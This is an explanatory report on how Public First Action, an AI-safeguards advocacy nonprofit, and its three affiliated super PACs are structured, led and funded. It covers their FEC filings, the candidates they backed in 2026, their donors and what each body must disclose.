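# How Public First Action and its super PACs are organized and funded

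## What are the parts of the Public First network?

The Public First network consists of four American political organizations that campaign for legal safeguards on artificial intelligence. Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded its central organization, the nonprofit Public First Action, in 2025. The other three are super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections. Jobs and Democracy PAC backs Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC backs Republicans, and Public First passes money to both of those PACs.

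### The launch

Carson and Stewart announced the effort in November 2025. They planned to set up one Republican and one Democratic super PAC and a nonprofit to argue for AI policy, and to raise $50 million, according to The Hill's account, quoted in Slashdot's *Two Former US Congressmen Announce Fundraising for Candidates Supporting AI Regulation*. The money would help elect candidates who would resist "those who aim to buy their way out of sensible AI regulation," they said in their press release. *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, a blog post by danieleth from soon afterwards, gave the goal as $50 million to $100 million for the 2026 elections, citing The New York Times.

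They meant to counter Leading the Future, a super PAC network that favors lighter regulation of AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers who launched it in August 2025, according to Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*. A news roundup from the Institute for Family Studies put the industry's planned spending at $100 million, which means Carson and Stewart set out to raise about half of what they expected to face.

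Leading the Future wants a single federal framework in place of state AI laws, and its first candidate ads tried to influence who would be elected to Congress. Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* describes one ad supporting Chris Gober, a Republican running for a House seat in Texas, and another opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator known for his work on AI safety who was running for Congress as a Democrat. The Public First network later spent more on Bores than on any other candidate.

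Public First Action wants transparency rules for the companies that build the most powerful AI models, export controls on AI chips, and targeted rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to a list of priorities that the AI company Anthropic (2026) published when it made its first gift to the group. The group also wants a strong federal framework and opposes preemption (a federal override of state laws) unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. However, in an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Carson called preemption "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produces a comprehensive approach.

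### The nonprofit and the super PAC as legal forms

A 501(c)(4) is named after the section of the US tax code that exempts "social welfare" organizations from income tax. It can accept gifts of any size from people or companies, and in most cases it does not have to disclose its donors publicly. It can lobby, commission polls, hold events and buy ads about policy. It can also do some election work, including giving to super PACs, as long as this is not its main activity, a limit that tax law defines rather vaguely. A 501(c)(4) that is a corporation, as Public First Action is, cannot give money to candidates for federal office.

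A super PAC exists to influence elections. It too may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, but it must name its donors and register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the accounts of federal political committees. In return for unlimited fundraising, it may not coordinate its spending with candidates. A treasurer setting up a super PAC can send a standard letter with the FEC's *Form 1, Statement of Organization*. The letter cites SpeechNow v. FEC, the court decision that opened the way to unlimited fundraising, and commits the committee to make no contributions to federal candidates, whether in cash, in goods and services, or through coordinated ads. Whenever the committee reports buying election ads on the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures*, the signer certifies, under penalty of perjury, that no candidate took part in or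 asked for the spending.

Organizers often set up both a nonprofit and a super PAC. After the 2016 election, six former Trump campaign aides created the nonprofit America First Policies, which was allied with a similarly named super PAC, America First Action. The super PAC spent $36.4 million in the 2018 election cycle, according to FactCheck.org's *America First Policies/America First Action* (2020). Hensel complained in *How to tell the difference between super PACs and dark money groups* that even veteran reporters called the nonprofit a super PAC. Reporters could make the same mistake with the Public First network.

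The network has both a nonprofit and super PACs partly because tax rules limit how much a nonprofit can spend on elections, while a super PAC has no such limit. Some donors also prefer to give to a nonprofit because they do not want their names published. Others want to pay for education or lobbying and stay out of elections. Anthropic (2026), for example, stated in July 2026 that both of its gifts to Public First Action were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". A super PAC exists to influence elections, so it would have little use for money on those terms, but a nonprofit can spend it on policy ads.

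In the Public First network, the nonprofit gives money to the super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* acknowledges that this practice is common in Washington, but objects to it here because it hides donors whom a super PAC would have to name. At Leading the Future, the money goes the other way, from the super PAC to its nonprofit, Build American AI.

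### Election ads and policy ads

The two legal forms differ most clearly in the ads they air. An independent expenditure is money spent openly urging people to vote for or against a candidate, without coordinating with any campaign. Issue advocacy promotes a policy without openly urging a vote.

The network began one campaign of each kind in February 2026, both of which Axios covered in *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Defending Our Values PAC made independent expenditures on ads backing Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who was up for re-election and wanted to restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. In Tennessee, Public First Action ran an ad supporting two bills by Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Kids Online Safety Act and the TRUMP America AI Act. This was issue advocacy because the ad was about legislation. Blackburn was also running for governor, as Urwin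 noted, so the ad may well have helped her with voters. That benefit does not by itself change the ad's legal category, which depends on what the ad urges.

Independent expenditures are disclosed in detail. On 10 June 2026, Jobs and Democracy PAC, the network's Democratic arm, reported spending $209,268.79 on digital ads and $212,520.26 on television in support of Bores (*Schedule E*, 2026). The form also gives the firm that received the money, the date, and the running total for that race.

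Ads without the words "vote for" are harder to classify. Under the FEC's rule, an ad can still count as an election ad if reasonable minds could not differ over whether it encourages people to elect or defeat a candidate. Campaign Legal Center (2024), a watchdog group, described in a legal complaint how this rule leaves room for interpretation. A super PAC ran ads in Montana that attacked the Senate candidate Tim Sheehy for "trying to buy" the seat and did not discuss policy. But some FEC commissioners concluded that the ads were not independent expenditures, because they began too long before the primary.

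Electioneering communications fall in between. These are broadcast, cable or satellite ads that name a federal candidate, reach that candidate's voters, and run within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. They don't have to urge a vote for or against the candidate. The FEC's *PUBLIC FIRST ACTION INC* profile page classifies the nonprofit as a filer of electioneering communications and not as a political committee, which fits a group that advertises about politicians but does not exist mainly to elect them.

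Public First Action announced a $15 million project to support Republican lawmakers who had backed AI guardrails, starting with more than $7 million in ads that featured Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. How the law treats each ad depends on its wording, where and when it runs, and whether the politician is a federal candidate at the time.

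### The four bodies side by side

| Body | Legal form | FEC number | Registered with the FEC | Purpose | Party served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | None as a political committee; C30003586 as a filer of electioneering communications | Not a registered committee; founded in 2025 | To educate the public about AI and promote policies that support safeguards | Works with both |
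| Public First | Super PAC | C00930503 | 12 December 2025 | To fund the two partisan super PACs | Both |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PAC | C00928374 | About 25 November 2025 (inferred) | To elect candidates who support AI safeguards | Democratic |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Super PAC | C00928390 | 25 November 2025 | To elect candidates who support AI safeguards | Republican |

The two exact dates come from the entries for Public First and Defending Our Values in the influence tracker of the newsletter Citation Needed. The date for Jobs and Democracy PAC is inferred from its FEC number, which is only 16 below that of Defending Our Values PAC. The FEC issues numbers roughly in order, so the two committees very probably registered together, around the time of the launch.

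The super PACs list one another as related organizations on their FEC registration forms. Defending Our Values PAC's *Statement of Organization* (2026), which its treasurer amended in January, lists Jobs and Democracy PAC and Public First, as does the *Statement of Organization* of August 2026. Public First Action appears on neither form. The "Public First" on them is clearly the super PAC, because the treasurer gave the F Street address in Washington that the super PAC uses, and the nonprofit's mailing address is on 18th Street.

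Public First mainly funds other committees and does no campaigning that voters would see, although Citation Needed's *Public First* calls it the network's lead super PAC. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which runs to 30 June, shows that nearly all its spending was contributions to other committees and none was independent expenditures. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) still showed no independent expenditures on 2 December 2026, a month after the midterm elections. The two partisan committees run the ads for and against candidates.

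### Which "Public First"?

At the launch there was no super PAC called Public First, and reporters used the name for different things. The Hill used it for the nonprofit, Gold for a "new organization" alongside a network of super PACs, and danieleth for the super PAC effort as a whole. Urwin's article still called the nonprofit Public First in a version dated 12 February 2026. The same day, Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift to "Public First Action, a new bipartisan 501(c)(4)."

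By then the short name belonged to a different body, the super PAC that had registered on 12 December. The longer name was also in use, since the donor list that Citation Needed compiled includes $50,000 from "Public First Action, Inc" on 24 December 2025. By the summer press coverage was mostly up to date, and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) described the current structure of one nonprofit and three PACs.

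Public First and Public First Action are probably a single nonprofit that Carson and Stewart renamed. Urwin credited "Public First" with the same $20 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action, and both names are linked to the same founders and the same work. Anthropic called the group "new" in February, which is consistent with its having started in November 2025.

It is less clear whether the nonprofit ever formally changed its name. The founders may have added "Action" in December to free the short name for the super PAC, or the nonprofit may have been Public First Action from the start and reporters dropped a word. FEC records do not settle the question, because the agency's profile of the nonprofit gives no former name and corporations register name changes with the state that chartered them, not with the FEC. The nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, with any amendments,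 would settle it. If the nonprofit was renamed, it was using the new name to make donations by 24 December 2025.

This confusion over names can mislead readers who are tracing donations. In the June article that described the structure correctly, Axios also wrote that Anthropic had given nothing more "to Public First" since its initial $20 million. A reader who knows the FEC's list of committees could take the $20 million for a corporate gift to a super PAC, but it went to the nonprofit on terms that keep it out of elections. The donor table in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) lists two organizations in three rows, as "Public First Action", "Public First Action, Inc" and "Public First". The FEC warns that spelling variations can split one contributor's total in this way.

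## Who runs each part, and why is there a super PAC for each party?

Public First Action's two founders each lead one of the partisan super PACs. Carson leads Jobs and Democracy PAC and Stewart leads Defending Our Values PAC, according to Citation Needed. Citation Needed names no separate leader for the super PAC called Public First.

| Body | Leader | Treasurer |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | Carson and Stewart are co-founders; its FEC profile names no board or officers | None named in its FEC profile |
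| Public First | None named separately | M'Liss Hadley |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Carson | Jorge Badillo |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Stewart | M'Liss Hadley |

Much less is public about who works under the founders at the nonprofit. Its spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, gave Transformer a statement about its aims. Neither the FEC's profile of the nonprofit nor the super PACs' forms name its directors, officers or senior staff, so these records don't show who manages the staff day to day or whether Carson and Stewart hold any formal office there. The nonprofit's annual tax return would list its directors and officers, but a new organization can file its first return many months after its first year ends.

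### What the treasurers answer for

A political committee cannot raise or spend money without a treasurer. Hadley, based in Phoenix, signs for Defending Our Values PAC and Public First and keeps the Republican committee's records. Badillo signs for Jobs and Democracy PAC.

Treasurers are responsible for the accounts, not the choice of candidates. They keep the records, check that contributions are legal, and file reports on time. In August 2026, Hadley signed the registration form of Defending Our Values PAC, certifying that it was true, correct and complete to the best of Hadley's knowledge. The form carries a warning that the signer can face penalties for false or incomplete information. The FEC normally pursues the committee when something goes wrong, but it can pursue a treasurer personally for knowingly violating the law or recklessly neglecting the job.

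Badillo's routine work includes answering questions from the FEC. In July 2026 an FEC analyst questioned Jobs and Democracy PAC's report covering 1 April to 3 June, partly because the committee seemed to have filed some 48-hour notices of ad spending late. In the PAC's *Response to Request for Additional Information* (2026), Badillo acknowledged the concern and described new procedures for staff and vendors. Badillo blamed the FEC's filing software for two other discrepancies, which involved donated production work for an ad and an ad buy that the vendor had refunded. Neither looks serious, but late notices matter more because voters need them before they vote.

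Public First seems to have no employees of its own, as its report for April to June 2026 itemizes no salaries. It reported paying $45,000 to The Money Wheel, a Phoenix firm, for compliance and accounting, and $15,000 to a communications consultant in San Francisco. These payments made up nearly all of its running costs in that period.

### What "affiliated" means on the form

The August form changed little. It lists the same treasurer and bank that Defending Our Values PAC gave in January and adds a second email address. It is dated 6 August 2025, more than three months before the committee registered, so the year is almost certainly a mistake for 2026.

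Line 6 of the form is for listing any connected organization, affiliated committee, joint fundraising representative or leadership PAC sponsor. Hadley entered Jobs and Democracy PAC and Public First there, and "affiliated committee" is the only one of these categories that fits them. Under FEC rules, committees are affiliated if the same person or group established, finances, maintains or controls them. The rule exists mainly for traditional PACs, which share a single contribution limit if they are affiliated, so an organization cannot get around the limit by opening more of them. Super PACs have no limit on the contributions they receive, so for them the label mainly indicates common control.

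The network's paperwork is not quite consistent on this. Public First reported its payments to Jobs and Democracy PAC as contributions to other committees, although the same report has a separate line for transfers to affiliates. The choice seems to make little difference.

Public First Action may be legitimately absent from line 6. It is not registered as a political committee, so it cannot be an affiliated one. It could be a "connected organization", but only if it set up a PAC, administers one, or pays its overheads. The FEC's rules exclude an organization that only contributes money. Citation Needed calls Public First Action the parent of the super PACs, which fairly describes the shared founders and funding. Whether it is legally a connected organization depends on who set up the committees and who pays to run them.

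Jobs and Democracy PAC and Public First share a street address, 1319 F Street NW in Washington, but they may share a mail service rather than an office. Public First's entry includes "PMB", the usual abbreviation for a private mailbox. The address is therefore weaker evidence of common control than a shared office would be.

### Carson's other post

Carson is also co-founder and president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a separate group that advocates for AI policy in Washington. ARI's *Team* page lists his earlier posts as congressman, under secretary of the Army, acting under secretary of defense and president of the University of Tulsa. Eric Gastfriend, the other co-founder, is ARI's executive director.

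Carson is the documented overlap between ARI and the network. ARI's page lists a "PAC Assistant" without naming the PAC, which could be unconnected to the network. ARI is not among the top donors that Transformer lists for either partisan super PAC, and Public First's report for April to June 2026 shows no money going to or from ARI. These records would not show a payment between ARI and Public First Action, or staff who work for both nonprofits.

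### Why one committee for each party

According to Urwin, the founders said at the launch that the two super PACs would help elect Democrats and Republicans who support stricter AI rules. Supporting candidates from both parties serves the founders' aim of passing legislation, because a cause backed by only one party stalls whenever the other is in power. Gizmodo wrote that groups on both sides of the AI fight "aren't tidily partisan".

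Having a super PAC for each party makes it easier to work with people who are loyal to one party, although a single bipartisan super PAC could also have backed candidates from both. A Democratic donor who wants AI safeguards may still refuse to help elect a Republican, because every seat counts toward control of Congress. With two super PACs, that donor can give to the one that backs Democrats.

Some donors seem to have used this choice to support only the Democratic side. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) lists Girish Sastry ($75,000) and Steven Adler ($10,000) among the top donors, but Transformer's page on the Republican committee does not. Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher and the largest individual donor on both lists, gave $100,000 to each committee, and Todor Markov of Meta gave $50,000 to each. The split made little difference to donors like these, who care about AI policy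 more than party.

Candidates and consultants also have reasons to prefer a separate super PAC for each party. Election ads must say who paid for them, and a Republican in a contested primary would rather not have help from a committee that is also spending millions on a New York Democrat. Campaign consultants in the United States mostly work for one party and can lose clients if they work for the other. Jobs and Democracy PAC (2026) bought ads for Alex Bores through Bryson Gillette, a Democratic firm.

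The rival network, Leading the Future, also has one committee for Democrats, Think Big, and one for Republicans, American Mission, according to *The AI factions*, a guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute (Gage, 2026). Paul Jorgensen, who researches campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told the Texas Tribune (2026) that AI groups were trying to "expand their reach within both parties" and that this would affect how members of Congress vote.

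In February 2026, Public First Action announced a questionnaire for candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general, with the same questions for both parties. The group asked for their views on transparency, child protection, the workforce, national security, whistleblowers, and the balance between federal and state rules, Axios reported.

### Whom each committee backed

The table shows independent expenditures up to 1 December 2026 from Transformer's tracker, which draws on FEC filings. The November results are mostly from Gage, and a dash means she gives no result.

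| Committee | Candidate | Position | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Alex Bores (D) | Supported | $15.03 million | Lost the June primary |
| | Valerie Foushee (D) | Supported | $1.62 million | – |
| | Gabe Evans (R) | Opposed | $599,445 | Lost in November |
| | Brian Poindexter (D) | Supported | $570,204 | Won in November |
| | Colin Allred (D) | Supported | $399,676 | – |
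| | Bob Brooks (D) | Supported | $263,250 | Won in November |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Carlos De La Cruz (R) | Supported | $1.49 million | Lost in November |
| | Celeste Maloy (R) | Supported | $998,739 | – |
| | Rhett Marques (R) | Supported | $959,908 | Lost in November |
| | Alexandra Mealer (R) | Supported | $904,612 | Lost in November |
| | Scott Singer (R) | Supported | $857,426 | Lost in November |
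| | Kevin Hern (R) | Supported | $808,341 | – |
| | John Cowan (R) | Supported | $758,576 | – |
| | Daniel Franzese (R) | Opposed | $740,265 | Singer won the nomination |
| | Pete Ricketts (R) | Supported | $262,625 | Won in November |
| | Briscoe Cain (R) | Opposed | $98,042 | – |

Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $18.49 million, more than twice the $7.88 million that Transformer records for Defending Our Values PAC. But about 81% of the Democratic total went to Bores's race. Outside that race, the Republican committee spent more than twice as much as the Democratic one and spread the money over more candidates. The nonprofit's own $15 million campaign for Republican lawmakers, which the Washington Examiner reported, shifts the overall spending further toward Republicans.

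### How the bets turned out

Gage writes of the network that "its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost." This fairly summarizes the November results but leaves out most of the money.

Bores had already lost in June. Adam Kovacevich of the tech industry group Chamber of Progress told Fortune (2026) that New York's 12th district was the only race up to then in which both sides of the AI fight had spent against each other. He said the network's side had wanted to be able to say that it "elected a vocal AI regulation champion." According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of the seat. Calvin shares the network's aims, and he credits the opponents' ads more than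 the $15 million spent on Bores' behalf.

The Democratic successes in November cost less. Gage counts four: Poindexter in Ohio, Brooks in Pennsylvania, Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1.4 million, or 8% of its total, on Poindexter and Brooks and against Evans, the Republican Rutinel beat. Transformer's tracker shows no independent expenditures by the PAC in support of Rutinel or Wiener. However, Public First Action helped Rutinel indirectly by giving $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, a PAC that backed him, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*.

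On the Republican side, Gage names four candidates who lost, De La Cruz, Marques, Singer and Mealer, and one who won, Ricketts. The four losers received about $4.2 million of the roughly $7 million the committee spent supporting candidates. Gage gives no result for Maloy, Hern or Cowan, so her own list doesn't establish that the candidates "mostly lost". If all three won, the record would be four wins and four losses. The losing candidates had all won the Republican nomination, so the committee's money may have helped more in primaries than the November results suggest. In Florida's 25th district, it spent nearly $1.6 million supporting Singer and opposing Franzese. Singer won the nomination and then lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported.

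The candidates' party explains much of this pattern. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, attributed the result to a rejection of President Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined. Republicans in competitive districts would probably have struggled whoever paid for their ads, and the Democrats might have won without the network. The November results are therefore poor evidence of how well either committee spent its money. They do show the value of having allies in both parties, since a network that backed only Republicans would have done very badly.

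Some critics object to the choice of candidates rather than the results. A reader commenting under Transformer's article on the network's donors complained that Public First Action funds "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety" against more moderate Republicans, and that it alienates potential allies on the left by spending in contentious primaries. The comment links to an essay in the newsletter One Thousand Means.

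The New York race supports the second complaint. Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety bill, and supported a moratorium on building data centers. So Jobs and Democracy PAC spent its largest sum on a contest between two supporters of AI regulation. There was still a case for the spending, because Bores was Leading the Future's top target, and leaving him undefended could have convinced other legislators that regulating AI would end their careers.

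The first complaint is harder to judge. Ricketts' position on chip exports matches one of the network's priorities but falls well short of supporting binding rules for AI companies. A Republican who agrees with the network on chips or child safety may help with those bills but not with others. Public First Action could address the criticism by publishing each candidate's questionnaire replies beside the amount spent on that candidate. Gage quotes Carson as saying after the election, "We showed our might," which is a claim about the network's strength and does not address either complaint.

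## How does money move between the parts?

Most of the network's money goes first to the nonprofit, Public First Action, which passes part of it to the three super PACs and spends the rest itself. A smaller amount comes from individual donors, mostly staff at AI companies, who give to the super PAC Public First. Public First passes most of that money to the two partisan super PACs.

### Money into the nonprofit

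Public First Action does not file regular public reports of its income, so its fundraising totals come from the group itself. In April 2026, Carson said the group had more than $50 million on hand, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. By then the nonprofit had also paid $5.5 million to the super PACs, so it must have raised at least $55 million. Anthropic, its only publicly known donor, had given $20 million of that.

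On 30 June the group announced that it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, Axios reported. Those ten days included the New York primary on 23 June, which Bores lost. The founders' original goal was $50 million.

Anthropic announced a second gift of $20 million on 21 July, bringing its total to $40 million. The group had also received $20 million in late June, which may have been the same money, although a person familiar with the matter told Axios in June that Anthropic had given nothing since February. If that was right, and the June total did not include a pledge, the group had raised more than $100 million by late July. If the June total already included the second gift, it had raised closer to $80 million.

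By the nonprofit's own totals, Anthropic had supplied less than 40% of its money by late July if the second gift was new, and less than half if the June total included that gift. These figures don't support Citation Needed's description of the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic.

### The terms of Anthropic's gifts

When Anthropic announced the first gift in February, it said the money was for public education about AI, support for safeguards, and American leadership in the technology. The announcement did not rule out using the money in elections. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented it as election money.

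In its much more specific July announcement, Anthropic ruled out using either gift to influence federal, state or local elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) also reported this condition. Anthropic's wording implies that the condition applied to the February gift from the start. The gift agreement, which is not public, would confirm that and show what counts as influencing an election.

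The nonprofit began paying the super PACs soon after the first gift, sending them $5.5 million between 17 and 24 February. The payments started five days after Anthropic's announcement. Other donors had clearly given far more than $5.5 million by April, but there is no public record of how much they had given by mid-February.

A restricted gift can also help election work indirectly. If Anthropic pays for policy ads and research, the nonprofit can save its unrestricted money for the super PACs. Spending on education also helps the nonprofit stay within the tax limit on its election work.

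### Money into the super PACs

The table shows how much each super PAC had raised by 30 September 2026, in millions of dollars, based on the donor lists in Transformer's tracker.

| Recipient | Total raised | From Public First Action | From Public First | From listed individuals | Other or unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | 20.74 | 15.40 | 4.05 | 0.24 | 1.05 |
| Defending Our Values PAC | 8.41 | 7.94 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
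| Public First | 4.91 | 1.00 | – | 3.91 | 0.00 |
| Sum | 34.06 | 24.34 | 4.35 | 4.31 | 1.06 |

The nonprofit and Public First together gave the Democratic committee $19.45 million and the Republican one $8.24 million, a split of about 70 to 30. Leading the Future divided its money evenly, sending its Democratic and Republican committees $5 million each in the first quarter of 2026 and $10 million each in the second.

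The New York primary accounts for much of the difference. Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit in the second-quarter reporting period, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The PAC spent most of its budget on Bores. Defending Our Values PAC received its money more gradually, including $1.85 million in February, $3 million on 16 April and about $3 million more between early June and the end of September.

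Public First's filing shows how quickly money could pass through the committee. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave it $1 million on 4 May, and it sent Jobs and Democracy PAC $750,000 on 22 May, $150,000 on 26 May and $400,000 on 3 June. Five AI company employees then gave a total of $2.4 million between 8 and 11 June. On 12 June, eleven days before the primary, Public First sent Jobs and Democracy PAC another $2 million.

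Donors to Public First let its managers decide how to divide their money between the parties. About 93% of the money it passed on went to the Democratic committee. The Republican committee received only one payment, $300,000 in February. Donors who chose Public First because it was bipartisan therefore mostly paid for Democratic campaigns.

The committee raised essentially nothing from July to September and spent about $15,000, leaving $478,562 in the bank, according to Transformer. Any new money for the partisan committees during those months came almost entirely from the nonprofit.

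### The individual donors

These are the largest individual donors to the three super PACs up to 30 September 2026.

| Donor | Employer | To Public First | To Jobs and Democracy PAC | To Defending Our Values PAC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Lofgren | Anthropic | $999,900 | – | $5,000 | $1,004,900 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | $1,000,000 | – | – | $1,000,000 |
| Jan Leike | Anthropic | $400,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
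| Michael Cohen | University of California | $500,000 | – | – | $500,000 |
| Shauna Kravec | Anthropic | $500,000 | – | – | $500,000 |
| Nicholas Joseph | Anthropic | $250,000 | – | – | $250,000 |
| Kate Woolverton | Google DeepMind | $250,000 | – | – | $250,000 |
| Todor Markov | Meta | – | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
| Girish Sastry | Self-employed | – | $75,000 | – | $75,000 |

Anthropic staff gave the three committees about $3.36 million, or 78% of the money from listed individuals. These were personal gifts, so the conditions on the company's donations do not apply to them. Public First could spend Amodei's $1 million for or against candidates, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) pointed out.

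Anthropic is therefore linked to the network in two ways. The company funds the nonprofit's policy work, and some of its employees fund the election ads. Reports that Anthropic paid for the ads confuse the company with its employees.

Individual donors supplied a small part of the super PACs' money. The listed individuals gave a total of $4.3 million, less than a fifth of what the nonprofit gave.

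### Counting each dollar once

Adding up the three super PACs' totals gives about $34.1 million, but this counts some money twice. When Amodei's gift passed through Public First to Jobs and Democracy PAC, it appeared in both committees' receipts. Taking out the $4.35 million that Public First passed on gives a better total:

- $20.74 million + $8.41 million + $4.91 million = $34.06 million
- $34.06 million − $4.35 million = $29.71 million
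- $24.34 million from the nonprofit ÷ $29.71 million = about 82%

Public First reported that its transfers totaled $4.34 million by 30 June, about $10,000 less than the tracker's figure for September. A payment over the summer could explain the difference, which is too small to affect the result.

Jobs and Democracy PAC's total needs a larger correction. It reported raising $20.74 million, but its listed donors gave about $19.70 million. Refunds from Bryson Gillette, an advertising firm, probably explain most of the roughly $1.04 million gap. In its August letter to the FEC, the PAC said it had used Line 15 of its report to record the firm's refund for an ad buy. That line counts toward total receipts, so the refund looked like new income.

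The letter gives no amount for that refund and covers only April to early June. But the committee's receipts up to 31 March included $979,408 from Bryson Gillette. This was almost certainly a refund too, since the firm was the committee's main ad vendor and had little reason to donate. It would explain all but about $60,000 of the gap. Excluding that money, the network's super PACs raised about $28.7 million, and the nonprofit supplied about 85% of that.

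Citation Needed's combined figure is much lower, at $12.9 million. It seems to leave out Public First's transfers, which avoids the double counting, but it also misses about $15.8 million from the nonprofit. The omission is visible in the page's figures for Jobs and Democracy PAC, which show $2.9 million raised and $16 million spent. Adding the missing payments gives about $28.7 million, matching the corrected total above.

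The nonprofit's payments are also easy to miss in the filings because they aren't listed as contributions. Defending Our Values PAC reported $5.33 million in receipts from 1 January to 3 June 2026, but only $461,000 of it as contributions. It listed the other $4.87 million (91%), which matches the nonprofit's payments, under "Other Federal Receipts", a line whose printed examples are dividends and interest. Public First put its $1 million from the nonprofit on the same line.

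All these totals stop at 30 September, five weeks before the election. The committees' post-election reports, due on 3 December 2026, cover the period up to 23 November and could change the figures. The change may be small for Defending Our Values PAC. Its independent expenditures up to 1 December were $7.88 million, only about $0.1 million more than its total spending through the end of September, and it still had $632,871 in the bank at that point, according to Transformer.

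### What the nonprofit pays for itself

The nonprofit's largest known project of its own is the $15 million campaign to support Republicans that it launched on 17 July 2026. The money was to pay for polling of conservatives about AI and more than $7 million in ads, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). The group planned to run ads over the following month for a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter control of semiconductors and other sensitive technology. It also planned to support members of Congress who had kept a federal override of state AI laws out of the annual defense bill.

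Press accounts differ on whether this was election work. Axios described the project as support for Republican candidates in the midterms, the Washington Examiner as support for lawmakers who had backed guardrails. Senator Josh Hawley, one of the four politicians named at the launch, was not up for election in 2026, so at least his ads were not meant to win him a seat that year.

Both outlets named Public First Action as the group behind the campaign, and the accounts of Defending Our Values PAC support this. The PAC reported no independent expenditures for any of the four politicians, and it spent about $2.9 million in total between early June and the end of September, too little to cover a $7 million ad campaign. Public First Action almost certainly paid for the ads directly.

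Public First Action also gives money to groups outside the network. For example, it granted $2 million to Latino Victory Fund, which backed Manny Rutinel in Colorado. In October 2026, it put another $3 million behind Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress in San Francisco, according to Punchbowl News, as cited in *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026). Zhou wrote that this could be more than his rival Connie Chan's campaign had received in total, excluding outside spending.

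The nonprofit is a corporation, so it could not legally give the $3 million "gift" described in the headline to Wiener's campaign. The money probably went to a pro-Wiener super PAC outside the network, since none of the network's own super PACs had reported buying ads for him by the start of December.

The nonprofit's known payments and plans add up to about $44 million: $24.3 million for the network's super PACs, $15 million for the Republican project, and $5 million for the Rutinel and Wiener efforts. That leaves at least $35 million of the money it had raised by July, and perhaps more than $55 million, depending on whether Anthropic's second gift was already counted in the June total. Some of it will have gone to salaries, lobbying and other policy ads, such as the one featuring Senator Blackburn in Tennessee. The group may also have kept a large reserve.

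Public First Action had enough money from other donors to pay for its election work without using Anthropic's. It paid about $29 million to super PACs and for the two outside efforts. Other donors had given at least $40 million by June, even if the June total included both of Anthropic's gifts. The totals don't show which donor's money paid for what, but they are consistent with the nonprofit keeping to Anthropic's terms.

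## What must the network disclose, and what can it keep private?

The network's super PACs must name nearly everyone who gives them a significant sum, while Public First Action can keep most of its donors private. When the nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC names the nonprofit as the donor, and the law usually doesn't require either group to disclose who gave the money to the nonprofit.

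### The reports and their deadlines

A super PAC that files quarterly sends the FEC reports on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 31 January in an election year, and sometimes just before and after an election. It reports independent expenditures sooner, in separate notices, but these show only what the committee bought and which candidates it supported or opposed.

| Activity | What the FEC or IRS receives | Donors it must name |
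|---|---|---|
| A super PAC raises money | Quarterly or monthly reports, plus some election reports | Anyone who gives more than $200 in a year |
| A super PAC buys election ads | A notice within 48 hours once it spends $10,000 on a race, or within 24 hours for $1,000 or more in the last 20 days | None on the notice |
| The nonprofit buys election ads itself | The same notices, plus a report for any quarter in which it spends more than $250 | Those who gave more than $200 for election purposes |
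| The nonprofit buys electioneering communications | A report within 24 hours once it spends more than $10,000 in a year | Those who gave $1,000 or more specifically for such ads |
| The nonprofit buys other policy ads | No FEC report | None |
| The nonprofit gives to a super PAC | An entry in the super PAC's next regular report | The nonprofit only |
| The nonprofit completes a tax year | An annual return, Form 990 | None |

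Many of the nonprofit's ads can fall outside the FEC's rules. In spring 2026 it ran an ad praising Representative Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and telling voters to call him about AI safeguards, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. The article appeared in April, before the start of the 30-day window before New Jersey's June primary, so the ad probably required no FEC report.

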